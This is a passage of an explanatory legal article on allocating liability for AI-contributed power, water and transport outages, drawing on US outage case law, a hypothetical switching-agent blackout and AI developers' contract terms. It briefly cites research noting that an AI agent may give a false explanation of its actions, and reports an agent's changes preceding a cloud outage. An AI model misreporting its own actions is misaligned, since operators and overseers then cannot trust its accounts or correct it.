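# Allocating Liability Between AI Model Developers and Infrastructure Operators After AI-Caused Outages

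## How AI enters power, water and transport systems, and who can be held liable

Electricity, water and transport companies use artificial intelligence (AI) for a growing part of their work. AI is software that learns patterns from data instead of following only the rules a programmer wrote. When it helps cause a blackout, a loss of water pressure or a day of canceled trains, the cost may stay with customers or move to the company that runs the service, the vendor that sold it the software, or the company that trained the underlying model. Contracts, court decisions, statutes and insurance policies determine who is liable, meaning who has a legal duty to pay for the loss.

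An AI-contributed outage is an interruption of service in which an AI system's output or action was one of the causes. The definition includes outages that also had other causes, because large outages seldom have only one. For example, the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada involved both untrimmed trees and a failed alarm program.

### Advice and action

Most of the AI in these industries does routine work. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of the trade publication's reporting, lists the use of AI in forecasting weather and electricity demand, deciding which trees to cut back from power lines, shifting customers' consumption away from peak hours, and pooling many small power sources. Santee Cooper, a utility in South Carolina, has turned to Google for AI forecasting. Other systems predict where outages will occur, flag equipment that needs maintenance,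 or suggest actions to control room staff.

Some AI systems only make forecasts or flag equipment for maintenance, and nothing changes until a person acts. Others, such as self-driving vehicles and coding agents that change live software, send commands themselves. An agent here is a program built on a language model that works toward a goal by choosing its own steps and using other software as tools. An outage in Amazon's cloud business followed changes made by the company's own agent, Kiro.

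Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, draw the same legal line between AI that advises and AI that acts. Where the AI only analyzes and presents information, a human makes the final decision and responsibility does not shift. Although people may slip into approving the system's recommendations without scrutiny, Reed and colleagues hold the organization responsible for countering that through training and procedure. Where the AI both makes and carries out the decision, the usual link between control and responsibility weakens, because the user sets the goal but the agent chooses the means, which can be ones nobody expected.

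Reed and colleagues doubt that an AI agent is comparable to an employee, for whom the employer already answers. An agent may confuse correlation with cause, have a different tolerance for risk from the company using it, and give a false explanation of what it did. They add that the law does not hold people absolutely responsible for their human agents or their machines. Responsibility depends on which risks people could foresee and what precautions they took, and an unpredictable system makes risks difficult to foresee.

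A single setting can move an AI system from advising to acting. A product that proposes a switching operation and waits for a click is advisory. If the click is no longer required, the same product, running the same model, carries out the operation itself. The person who changes the setting may not think of it as a legal decision.

### The New York audit

On 17 September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water companies to file an inventory of every use of AI in their operations within 60 days, by mid-November. Utility Dive reports that the companies must also disclose their AI policies and procedures, which the commission will judge against commonly accepted governance frameworks. According to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026), companies will then report twice a year and must state whether each system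 uses classical machine learning or a generative model, the type that produces text or code.

The commission's concerns include fabricated outputs, misconfiguration, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", a system's tendency to fail when conditions differ from those it was built for. Its broad definition of an AI system covers any machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments", so a tree-trimming forecast and an agent that opens breakers belong in the same inventory.

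Most of the AI deployments that regulators and companies have named so far only give advice. The New York Power Authority analyzes drone images to plan vegetation clearing. National Grid uses GridCARE to help free up grid capacity for very large new customers. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, uses AI in customer service and to find failing equipment before it affects customers. In October, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel asked their state's regulator for a similar review, according to Greenwich Free Press' *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe*.

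These filings could matter in court as well as to regulators. Negligence claims often depend on what a company knew beforehand, and a utility that has described a system and its safeguards to a regulator will find it hard to claim ignorance later.

### The chain of parties

Several companies are usually involved when an infrastructure service uses AI. The developer trains the AI model and supplies access to it. The integrator builds a working product on that model. The operator is the utility, water company, railway, airline or road authority that runs the service and uses the product. Customers buy the service. Bystanders have no contract with anyone in the chain but can still be harmed by an outage, like a driver who crashes at a junction where the traffic lights have failed.

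| Party | What it controls | What it often does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, testing and release of the model; the terms of access | Which breakers, valves or signals a product can reach |
| Integrator | The instructions and tools given to the model; the commands the product can send | Untested weaknesses in the model; daily practice in the control room |
| Operator | Whether to buy; what equipment to connect; staffing, supervision and manual fallback | Failures that the developer or integrator saw earlier |
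| Customer | Its own backup, such as a generator, and its own insurance | Whether AI runs any part of the service |
| Bystander | Almost nothing | That the chain exists |

The third column largely follows Reed and colleagues, who argue that no single party has a complete picture, because commercial secrecy keeps some knowledge from being passed down the supply chain and some risks appear only when the components run together in live use. They conclude that the organization using the AI should remain primarily responsible, with duties for the others in proportion to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Microsoft, itself a large seller of AI services, funded the project behind the paper. The paper covers regulatory duties, not compensation, but its point about scattered knowledge applies to both.

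The meaning of "deployer" varies between sources. Reed and colleagues use it for the integrator, the company between the developer and the operator. The European Union's AI Act uses it for the operator, the organization that uses the system, and calls the developer the "provider".

### The outages of November 2026

A run of failures in the United States drew wide press attention to AI in infrastructure, though the connection to AI turned out to be weaker than many people assumed. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists the failures, including that of Microsoft's email and workplace tools on 11 November. Two days later, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, stopped departures nationwide. On 16 November, JPMorgan Chase had payment delays and United Airlines held its flights because of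 a fault in its own systems. Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) had failures on 17 November.

The grounding of flights was the most serious for the public. According to the FAA's account in Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds flooded the agency's telecommunications network and disrupted radar feeds and radio at 17 of its 22 en route control centers. Departures stopped at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time and resumed at 8:15 p.m. Some 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the stop began, and all landed safely. Operators canceled about 12,462 flights that day, not all of them because of the stop. The harm was overwhelmingly lost time and money, which courts are most reluctant to compensate.

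AI came under suspicion partly because the FAA had extended SMART, an AI-driven planning tool, to all 22 regions three days earlier. Bot Mutiny's *The FAA Grounded Every US Flight Days After Expanding an AI Tool* (2026), a blog post that relies on other outlets' reporting, describes SMART as drawing on about 200 data streams to recommend schedules. The FAA said SMART was unrelated, calling it a data aggregator that does not feed the air traffic control system. Later evidence supports the agency. The FAA's network contractor, L3Harris, traced the flood to two types of router that could not work together. In *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, Hanson (2026) reports that the company believes a recent switch of one circuit from copper wire to fiber had made the incompatibility worse.

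The ground stop did not involve AI, but it shows how a dispute along a supply chain can begin. The FAA attributed the instability to its old network equipment and said it was investigating the network that L3Harris operates. L3Harris pointed to incompatible routers and, *FAA leader to face Congress* (Funk, 2026) reports, asked their manufacturer to change the software. It also said it had completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without trouble. Both accounts may well be accurate, and each attributes part of the cause to another party.

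Officials linked some of the outages to AI indirectly. AI tools now find security flaws in software much faster than before, and companies and agencies rush to install patches, which sometimes break old systems. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" after patching that followed an October alert about flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, and that this had happened at the NSA. Senator Mark Warner described pressure to patch everything "immediately, often all at once" in eNCA's *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (2026). *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that banks gave a similar explanation, though JPMorgan publicly blamed a software bug.

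Not everyone accepted this account. *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin passed on a technology expert's suggestion that AI programs rewriting code could be responsible. Mullin described a general mechanism but gave no evidence about any particular failure, and Microsoft had expressly ruled out AI as the cause of its own outage, which it attributed to a latent defect in a network fix. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, complained with better reason that "no one has fully explained anything" (ABC News, *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, 2026). The public accounts come mostly from organizations with a stake in who is blamed.

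If the patching account is right, a claim against an AI developer would be hard to make. The model found a real flaw, and the operator chose when to install the fix and how much to test it first. A claimant would have to argue that finding the flaw caused the blackout. A claim against an operator that patched carelessly seems far more plausible.

In accounts published by the start of December 2026, none of the organizations that went down attributed its failure to an AI system's own action. The November cases therefore cannot show how a court would divide the loss if an AI system had caused an outage. A court would start from rules developed for ordinary software, manufactured parts and utility service.

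### A blackout to follow through the law

An invented case makes those rules easier to compare. An electricity distributor with 200,000 customers uses a switching agent, a program that reroutes power by opening and closing breakers. An integrator built the agent on a developer's model. The product includes a step in which a human approves each switching order, but that step is turned off when the agent opens the wrong breaker. Power is out for ten hours.

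| Loss | Amount | Legal type |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' lost business | $90m | Pure economic loss |
| Injuries | $5m | Personal injury |
| Damage to customers' property | $4m | Property damage |
| The distributor's own costs | $1m | Economic loss of the operator |
| Total | $100m | |

The distributor pays the integrator $2m a year, and the integrator pays the developer $0.3m a year. The $100m loss equals 50 years of the integrator's fees and about 333 years of the developer's. Spread evenly, it comes to $500 a customer, though real losses would be concentrated among businesses.

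Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. A restaurant that loses an evening's takings because it has to close has suffered pure economic loss, but any food that spoils in its freezer is property damage. Courts treat pure economic loss much less favorably than property damage, and it makes up nine-tenths of the losses in this blackout.

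Claims by injured people usually begin with negligence, a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone to whom the careless party owed that care. A distributor that connected the agent to live breakers without testing it would be an obvious defendant. Gross negligence is an extreme lack of care, as when managers know the agent opened the wrong breakers in trials and let it run unsupervised anyway. Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness, but in product cases the claimant must still show a defect, so a householder with a ruined freezer would have to prove that something was wrong with the agent. In the United States, the component-part doctrine determines when the supplier of a part is liable for harm caused by the finished product. If courts accept that software fits those terms, the part would be the developer's model and the finished product would be the switching agent.

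Contracts can move the loss again. A liability cap limits what one party can owe another, often to twelve months' fees, which would hold the distributor's claim against the integrator to $2m. Many courts will not enforce a cap if the party it protects was grossly negligent. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, usually from outsiders' claims. An integrator that had given one might have to reimburse the distributor for what the distributor paid an injured customer.

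When several parties are responsible, apportionment divides the loss among them by percentage. If a jury put 20 percent of the $5m in injuries on the integrator, its share would be $1m. Plaintiffs may not be able to collect that share if the integrator is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the damages it could owe. An integrator with $3m in assets loses the same $3m whether the judgment is for $10m or $100m, so the larger figure gives it no extra reason to be careful.

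## What operators owe customers when service fails

An electricity distributor can recover from its integrator or the developer only money that it has lost or been required to pay. After most blackouts, this is a small part of the total loss, because customers have little right to compensation.

### The limit in the tariff

A US utility sets out its prices and terms of service in a tariff, which takes effect once the state utility commission approves it. The tariff binds customers much as a contract would, although they do not negotiate or sign it. The Texas Lawbook, a legal news service, describes a Texas tariff as essentially a contract that state law imposes.

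Tariffs usually have a clause on interruptions. In 1977, the clause for Consolidated Edison (Con Edison), New York City's electricity supplier, made the company liable for outages caused by gross negligence but not for those its employees caused through ordinary negligence. New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, had drawn much the same line for a telegraph company in *Weld v. Postal Telegraph-Cable Co.* (1910).

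The exemption clause defeats most small claims. Several New Yorkers won judgments for food that spoiled in the 1977 blackout, and Con Edison appealed. The New York Appellate Term reversed the awards in *Lo Vico v. Consolidated Edison Co* (1979) because the Public Service Commission had validly approved the exemption. New York courts have since rejected claims for a damaged refrigerator and for spoiled food because the customers could not prove gross negligence or could not show that the utility caused the outage.

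The usual defense of the liability limit is that a utility must serve everyone in its territory at a regulated price. It cannot refuse a factory that would lose millions in an hour without power, or charge that factory more for the risk. Full liability would therefore raise every household's bill to insure the customers with the most to lose, who could have bought generators. This is a decent argument for limiting liability for lost business, but a weaker one when a person dies in an unheated house, and it doesn't justify excusing a company that was careless with its own equipment.

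### The 1977 blackout in court

On the evening of 13 July 1977, two lightning strikes 18 minutes apart cut transmission lines that linked Con Edison to neighboring utilities. Within about an hour of the first strike, the whole system was down. About three million customers lost power, and Con Edison took about 25 hours to fully restore service.

Food Pageant, a grocery chain, sued Con Edison for spoiled food and lost business. Because of the tariff, the trial judge told the jurors they could find for the chain only if Con Edison had been grossly negligent, which in New York means failing to use even slight care. The jurors found that it had been and awarded $40,500. The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, upheld the verdict in *Food Pageant v. Con Edison* (1981).

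The most damaging evidence concerned the control room. Within seven minutes of the first strike, the New York Power Pool, which coordinated the state's utilities, was talking to William Jurith, Con Edison's system operator that night. After the second strike, it told him to shed load, meaning to cut off some customers to save the rest of the system. It repeated the request several times before the collapse, and the trial record supported the charge that Con Edison did not comply. The chain also argued that Jurith lacked the experience for the job. Technicians who could have run the company's gas turbines had gone home earlier that evening.

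Con Edison objected that the chain had called no expert to explain sound engineering practice. The judges answered that jurors could assess the staffing decisions and the employees' conduct without one. A plaintiff who can explain simply who was in charge and what they ignored may not need to prove much about the engineering.

A $40,500 award is small for a large utility, but claims over the blackout exceeded $200m. New York City and 14 public corporations brought one of the largest suits, and in *Koch v. Consolidated Edison Co. of New York, Inc* (1984) the New York Court of Appeals held that the grocery verdict had settled the question of gross negligence in their case too. Con Edison pointed out that small-claims courts had reached the opposite conclusion, but by statute small-claims findings do not bind anyone in other cases. The court also noted that Con Edison had known during the grocery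 trial what a loss could cost it later, and so had every reason to defend itself fully. A distributor facing its first trial over an AI-contributed outage would be in the same position, since one jury's view of its conduct could govern every customer's claim.

The judges allowed the city damages for physical injury to people and property, and they left a jury to decide whether Con Edison should have foreseen the looting that followed. They refused the extra wages of police, firefighters and hospital staff because governments generally cannot charge others for performing their functions. They also refused lost taxes, transit fares and betting receipts as speculative. They reasoned that interruptions will happen from time to time, and that public bodies cannot expect to recover whenever the local economy suffers. That reasoning does not clearly apply to a private shop, and Food Pageant's award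 had included lost business.

Con Edison also had a defense against people injured in places where they were not its customers. Julius Strauss bought electricity from Con Edison for his apartment in Queens, but his landlord held the account for the stairs and hallways. The blackout stopped the building's electric water pump, and on the second day Strauss went to the basement for water, fell on the dark, defective stairs and was hurt. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty Co* (1985), the New York Court of Appeals dismissed his claim against Con Edison by five votes to two, even though the company's gross negligence was by then beyond dispute.

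Judge Judith Kaye, writing for the majority, accepted that the injury may have been foreseeable but said courts must keep liability within "controllable limits". If Strauss could sue, so could a tenant's guests, people making deliveries and the customers of every store that lost power. Kaye saw no rational place to draw the line once people could sue without a contract with the utility for the place in question. She relied in part on an earlier case in which an explosion had cut off a car plant's electricity and the court had refused the hourly workers their lost day's pay. The majority did not decide whether a customer's spouse, hurt at home, could sue.

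Judge Bernard Meyer's dissent objected that Con Edison had offered no evidence that such claims would cripple it. The company could ask its regulator for higher rates, a lower return to shareholders or both to pay the judgments. Meyer found the outcome perverse because the more people a company injured through gross negligence, the less it would owe. He would have required Con Edison to prove that its exposure was catastrophic before the court limited its duty. That seems the better approach where the figures are available, and an AI-contributed outage in a mid-sized district might produce injury claims that a utility could easily pay. But the majority's rule applies regardless of the figures, and in 1994 the court also rejected claims by commercial tenants.

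### Texas after the 2021 storm

Winter Storm Uri, in February 2021, led to the largest body of outage litigation in the United States. As electricity supplies ran short, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages most of the state's grid, ordered utilities to cut power to some customers to prevent a collapse. The emergency lasted four days. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that more than 240 people died and that some estimates of the damage exceed $300bn. *Texas Courts Cold as Ice to Winter Storm Uri Victims* (Curriden, 2026) reports that 31,600 residents and businesses sued more than 220 energy companies, and that 1,304 insurance companies joined them to recover what they had paid to 287,000 customers.

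Five years on, no case had reached trial and lawyers had not taken a single witness deposition. The courts had removed most of the defendants:

| Defendants | What the courts decided | Position |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT | Immune as a government agency, by 5 votes to 4 (2023) | Out |
| Natural gas companies | Their conduct was too remote from the customers (2023) | Out |
| Power generators | No duty to retail customers to supply continuous power (2023) | Out since March 2026 |
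| Distribution utilities | Negligence and nuisance claims dismissed; gross negligence may be pleaded again (2025) | Pending |

A Houston appeals court held, The Texas Lawbook reported, that Texas does not recognize a duty on wholesale generators to keep electricity flowing to retail customers, with whom they do not deal directly. The state supreme court let that decision stand on 27 March 2026, without hearing oral argument or giving reasons (Curriden, 2026, *SCOTX Ends Winter Storm Uri Litigation Against Power Generators*). The ruling matters for anyone far up a supply chain, including AI developers, who are even further from households than generators are.

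The distribution utilities most closely resemble the distributor in the hypothetical blackout. An appeals court held in 2024 that they owed no ordinary duty of care over emergency power cuts, but that their tariffs allowed claims of gross negligence and intentional nuisance. The utilities then took the case to the Supreme Court of Texas, which decided *In re Oncor Electric Delivery Co. LLC* in June 2025. The court permanently dismissed the nuisance claims because the alleged nuisance was the cold, which the utilities had not created. It also found the gross negligence allegations insufficient, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them.

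Gross negligence is harder to prove in Texas than in New York. Under Texas law, the conduct must involve an extreme degree of risk, judged objectively, and the defendant must have actually known of the risk and gone ahead with "conscious indifference" to other people's safety. An error of judgment or a moment's thoughtlessness does not qualify.

The plaintiffs alleged that the utilities had promised to rotate the outages but left some homes without power for days. They also alleged that the utilities had cut power to gas facilities that fed the power stations, despite a warning about this a decade earlier. One utility's list of critical sites grew nearly fivefold within days of the storm's start, which suggested that it could have drawn up a proper list beforehand.

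The justices accepted all this for the sake of argument. But utilities must by law follow ERCOT's guidelines, and the plaintiffs had not alleged that the companies could have done better while obeying them. When the guidelines plausibly required a company's conduct and the company followed them, courts presume that it was not consciously indifferent. The justices left open the possibility, however, that poor planning before the storm, or decisions in the days after the first orders, amounted to gross negligence.

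Plaintiffs had until 9 January 2026 to file revised claims, and most did. The utilities have asked the trial judge to dismiss these too, and Curriden reports that they plan to appeal if they lose. Davidson (2026), in *Court tosses investment firm’s Winter Storm Uri claims*, reports that an appeals court dismissed a separate case brought by a firm formed to acquire storm victims' claims and sue on them.

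The defendants' success was expensive. Analysts working with Curriden's publication estimated that the companies involved, including insurers, had spent between $400m and $480m on outside lawyers in five years. A utility that never pays a customer can still face large legal costs, and it may want to recover them from whoever supplied the faulty software.

### Water

The classic American case on failed water supply is *H.R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.*, decided by the New York Court of Appeals in 1928. A private company had contracted with the city of Rensselaer to supply water, including to its fire hydrants. When a warehouse caught fire, the hydrants allegedly lacked pressure and the building burned. The owner sued the water company and lost. Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that the company had promised the water to the city, and that a duty to every property owner a hydrant might protect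 would extend its liability without sensible limit.

Cardozo also distinguished between setting a harmful force in motion and failing to provide a benefit. The line is not always easy to draw, but it matters for AI systems that control equipment. If a program lowers the pressure in the water mains by mistake, the result looks like the failure to provide a benefit in *Moch*. If the same program overdoses the water with chlorine and poisons people, the supplier has sent something dangerous into their homes and has no obvious defense under *Moch* or a clause on interruptions. The electrical equivalent of the overdose would be an agent that energizes a line while a crew is repairing it.

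Direct customers are better placed than the warehouse owner. In *Koch* the judges stressed that *Moch* concerned hydrants, not the water that the company sold to homes and factories. But many water suppliers are public bodies, and governments in the United States are immune from suit except where a statute allows it. These statutes often cap damages. The Texas Tort Claims Act treats a city's water and sewer service as a governmental function and caps the city's liability for a single event at $500,000 for all injuries and $100,000 for property damage. Under these caps, a city water department that caused the $5m in injuries and $4m in property damage of the invented blackout would owe at most $600,000, even if its managers had behaved recklessly.

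### Stranded passengers

Airlines owe more than utilities do, though mostly in refunds. Under US Department of Transportation rules, an airline that cancels a flight must refund the fare if the passenger decides not to travel, whatever the cause. Airlines therefore owed refunds for flights canceled because of the FAA's ground stop in November 2026, for which they were not to blame. Federal rules do not require compensation for lost time. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 also blocks most state-law claims about fares, routes and service, although the US Supreme Court held in *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995) that passengers can enforce promises the airline itself made.

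A large software failure tested the rules in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Delta Air Lines recovered more slowly than its rivals and canceled about 7,000 flights over several days. Passengers sued Delta, and both Delta and some passengers sued CrowdStrike. Those suing Delta alleged that it had refused full refunds or had offered partial ones only if they gave up further claims. In May 2025 Judge Mark Cohen of the federal court in Atlanta narrowed the suit but let passengers pursue claims that Delta had broken its refund promises.

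Cohen also allowed some claims under the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs international flights. The treaty makes an airline liable for damage caused by delay unless it proves that it took all measures that could reasonably be required, so passengers do not have to prove carelessness. In 2024 this liability was capped at about $7,000 a passenger. If an AI scheduling tool had stranded the crews, the airline would have to explain how it had tested the tool and what its staff did when the schedules stopped making sense.

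Domestic passengers recover less. Someone with a $400 ticket who gives up on the trip gets $400 back, but no compensation for missing a day's work worth $600. The passenger also pays for a $200 hotel room unless the airline had promised to cover it. Most large US airlines promise rooms when the cause of an overnight delay was within their control, and passengers can enforce that promise.

### Claims after the Iberian blackout

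On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all power, in most places for many hours. Spanish law has no equivalent of the gross negligence clause. A 2000 decree on electricity supply gives customers an automatic discount when their interruptions over a year exceed a set limit, up to a tenth of the annual bill, or €80 for a household that pays €800 a year. The decree also lets customers sue for their actual losses, which on paper leaves them much better off than customers in New York or Texas.

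A customer must still establish who was responsible, and the local distributor can argue that the failure came from elsewhere on the grid. The Spanish government's report of June 2025 attributed the collapse to a voltage surge. It blamed the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, for scheduling too few power stations able to control voltage, and generators for not absorbing the surge as they should have. Red Eléctrica and the generators each disputed their part. A large company such as Repsol, an oil group that said it would seek compensation, can afford engineers and years of litigation over that disagreement, but a café with €500 of spoiled stock cannot, so the café tends to bear its own loss even where no tariff protects the operator.

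### Turning off the human check

In American electricity cases, a company's liability to its customers depends almost entirely on whether it was grossly negligent. In the hypothetical blackout, the customers' lawyers would first point to the disabled approval step as evidence of gross negligence.

Automatic switching is not reckless in itself. Protective relays have opened breakers without human approval for a century, because a fault leaves no time for it. A language-model agent has a wider choice of actions than a relay and less predictable reasons for choosing them. No court seems to have decided whether running such an agent unsupervised on live equipment is gross negligence, so the answer has to come from the existing tests.

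Customers would have a fair chance under New York's test. Con Edison lost in 1981 over a poorly prepared person in a critical post and instructions that the control room did not carry out. An agent running unsupervised at night, never tested on the local network, is a close analogy, and jurors could probably assess it without an expert. The distributor would reply that the test requires only slight care, and that it met that standard if it ran trials, blocked the agent from the most important breakers or kept a dispatcher on duty who could reverse the agent's commands.

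In Texas, the customers would need to show what managers actually knew. If a technician accidentally left the step off after an update, the claim fails because that is inadvertence. If managers already knew from trials that the agent made errors, the claim looks strong. The case is harder if a distributor turned off the step after months of clean results, in order to restore power faster in storms. That decision was considered and probably not grossly negligent, even though it turned out badly.

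The Texas rule has the awkward side effect of protecting companies that never test their agents, because they have fewer bad results on file. The protection is only partial, since a defendant need not have foreseen exactly how the harm would occur. A written warning from the integrator that the agent needs supervision might be enough to prove awareness.

Guidelines could decide many of these cases. A distributor that removed human approval for switching orders would lose the Texas presumption in its favor if the grid operator's rules required that approval. If the rules permitted automatic switching, the lack of approval alone would prove little.

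### Who bears the $100m

In the hypothetical blackout, the distributor pays only its own costs of $1m under ordinary negligence. If it is found grossly negligent, it also pays for the injuries and property damage.

| Loss | Amount | Ordinary negligence | Gross negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' lost business | $90m | Customers | Customers |
| Injuries | $5m | Injured people | Distributor |
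| Damage to customers' property | $4m | Customers | Distributor |
| The distributor's own costs | $1m | Distributor | Distributor |
| Distributor's total | | $1m | $10m |

The $10m total is calculated as if every injured person were a customer. If tenants in shared hallways and drivers at dark junctions suffered $2m of the injuries, the *Strauss* rule would reduce the distributor's total to $8m.

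The businesses are less certain to bear the $90m loss than the table suggests. *Food Pageant* is the main authority against that allocation, because a customer proved gross negligence and kept an award that included lost business. More recent evidence from Texas supports leaving business losses with customers. CenterPoint Energy's *Commitments and Contingencies*, the litigation note in its 2025 annual report, describes suits over outages after Hurricane Beryl in 2024. In December 2025 the court ruled for the company against a business that had claimed for outage losses. The following month it refused to dismiss claims for personal injury and property damage, and the company appealed. So $1m to $10m is a reasonable range for the distributor's exposure, with a small chance of a much larger figure in a state that follows New York.

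Insurance may not cover even the $10m. CenterPoint has liability policies for injury and property damage, but two of its insurers have refused to pay for the outage cases because the policies exclude a failure to supply. The distributor could then ask its regulator to let it recover the money through higher rates, as Judge Meyer suggested Con Edison might. If the regulator allowed it to recover the full amount, the 200,000 customers would pay an average of $50 each toward compensating the others.

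## What contracts between developers, vendors and operators provide

A distributor that has lost $10m in a blackout will try to recover the money from the companies behind the switching agent. Its claim against the integrator starts with their contract, and the integrator's claim against the developer starts with a separate one.

Large developers publish standard terms that bind any business that signs up without negotiating. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* have applied since 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms and summarizes them with a language model. The current version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Services Agreement, took effect on 1 January 2026. Google's cloud terms, which cover its Gemini models, are dated 12 October 2026. The buyer is often an integrator, as in the hypothetical blackout.

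### Restrictions on infrastructure use

Google has the strictest rule. Google (2025) forbids buyers to use its cloud services for "High-Risk Activities", such as air traffic control, where a failure could reasonably be expected to cause death, injury, or damage to property or the environment. ConductAtlas reports that Google extended the ban to AI agents in October 2026. The ban probably covers an agent that switches live breakers, since a blackout can foreseeably stop medical equipment in people's homes. It is much less likely to cover the kind of forecasting Santee Cooper wants from Google, because staff decide what to do with the forecast.

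Anthropic allows infrastructure work on conditions. Its *Usage Policy*, whose current version ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026, prohibits helping anyone destroy or disrupt power grids, water treatment or transport systems. That rule is aimed at sabotage, and the policy does not exclude any industry as such. Separate requirements apply when hardware acts on a model's output without human approval and could injure people, for example by controlling high-voltage circuits or industrial processes. A qualified person must be able to observe the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop or hold a safe state if that person intervenes or the connection to Anthropic fails. Limits on voltage, pressure and the like must come from the equipment itself or from a controller that works independently of the model.

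These requirements do not apply if a qualified person reviews each command before the equipment carries it out. The switching agent in the hypothetical blackout would therefore be exempt if the approval step was on. If the step was off, the integrator would breach the policy unless a qualified person was watching and an independent controller enforced the limits. That applies even if a technician at the distributor changed the setting, because Anthropic holds the buyer responsible for its users' conduct as well as its own.

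The policy follows its list of physical actions with a reminder that the general rules "prohibit actions related to weapons, critical infrastructure, violence, and surveillance." Taken literally, that would rule out any automatic switching on a grid. A narrower reading seems right, because the general rule on infrastructure covers only destruction, disruption and unauthorized access, but an integrator that sells to utilities should get Anthropic to confirm it in writing.

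The requirements for equipment are fairly new. In August 2025 Anthropic said its high-risk rules covered matters such as legal, financial and employment advice, and applied only where the output reached consumers. They exempted business-to-business uses, which would have included a product sold to a utility.

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 barred automating high-stakes decisions about critical infrastructure without human review. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users of its agentic features responsible for what the agents do and for supervising them at a level that suits the possible consequences. Microsoft's product terms have long put high-risk use at the buyer's own risk and required the buyer to defend Microsoft against resulting claims. Amazon's service terms describe its AI services as not intended for critical systems whose failure could injure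 people or damage property, and leave buyers liable if they use the services that way.

A buyer that breaks these rules can also lose the service. Google may suspend a buyer immediately for prohibited use. Anthropic may do so if it reasonably believes that the buyer or one of its users is violating the policy, and it accepts no liability for losses from a suspension. A utility that depends on the agent could lose it during a storm and have no claim for its losses.

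### Warranties, excluded losses and caps

| Clause | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty | None on quality; "as is" | Service matches its documentation; otherwise "as is" | Disclaimed as far as the law allows |
| Lost profits and other consequential loss | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Cap | Fees for the previous 12 months | Fees for the previous 12 months | Fees for the previous 12 months, or $500 if greater |
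| Exceptions to the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, willful misconduct, unpaid fees | Indemnities, fraud, infringement of the other side's intellectual property, unpaid fees |
| Developer indemnifies buyer for | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Buyer indemnifies developer for | Its inputs; breaches of the usage policy | Its own applications and content; breaches of the agreement | Its own data and applications; breaches of the use policy |

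The OpenAI column follows the May 2025 version of the agreement. According to ConductAtlas, the current version keeps the twelve-month cap and the exclusion of consequential loss. Google's figure comes from a clause quoted by ConductAtlas, which has since withdrawn some of the Google clauses it had published. Microsoft and Amazon also generally limit their liability to twelve months' fees.

A warranty is a promise about quality, and breach of warranty is the most natural contract claim after a product fails. Anthropic gives no such warranty, and buyers must judge whether an output suits their purpose and whether a person should review it. OpenAI warrants that its service will match its documentation in all material respects. That would help the integrator only if the model failed to do something the documentation describes, and a general description of a model's abilities is unlikely to include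 opening the right breaker on a particular network. OpenAI accepts no liability for test versions, so an integrator that built on a preview model could not recover damages even up to the liability cap.

The next clause excludes certain categories of loss, whatever the amount. Direct loss, such as the price of a service that did not work, follows naturally from the breach, while consequential loss, such as lost profits, depends on the buyer's own circumstances. Both Anthropic and OpenAI exclude consequential loss even if they could have foreseen it.

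Most of the distributor's $10m in losses may count as consequential damages. The $1m for its own costs, mainly emergency crews, has a fair chance of counting as direct. The other $9m went to injured people and owners of damaged property. The Uniform Commercial Code, the model law that most US states have adopted for sales of goods, lists injury to people or property from a breach of warranty as consequential damage. Courts disagree about how far the code applies to software services, but the integrator's lawyers would cite it.

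The cap limits any damages that the exclusion leaves recoverable. Anthropic applies it to negligence and strict product liability claims as well as breach of contract, so a buyer cannot avoid it by suing on a different legal theory. The cap also does not depend on how dangerous the use is, so a company that spends $0.3m a year on a model to summarize meetings has the same cap as one that spends $0.3m a year on a model to operate circuit breakers.

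OpenAI's liability cap has an exception for gross negligence. If OpenAI knew that a model gave dangerous answers about switching and concealed it, an integrator could claim more than twelve months' fees under the contract itself. An Anthropic buyer would have to persuade an arbitrator or court that the law overrides the cap. Both companies send disputes to arbitration, a private hearing before a decision-maker the parties agree on or an institution appoints. Arbitration rarely produces published rulings, so other operators may not learn of a weakness that an earlier claim exposed.

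Liability caps are normal in the AI industry. The website State of AI cites a March 2025 finding by TermScout, a contract-data company, and Stanford's CodeX center that 88 percent of AI vendors limit their own liability and 33 percent indemnify buyers against intellectual property claims. These percentages are secondhand, and the same page gives a figure for Anthropic's cap that conflicts with Anthropic's published terms.

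### Indemnities in each direction

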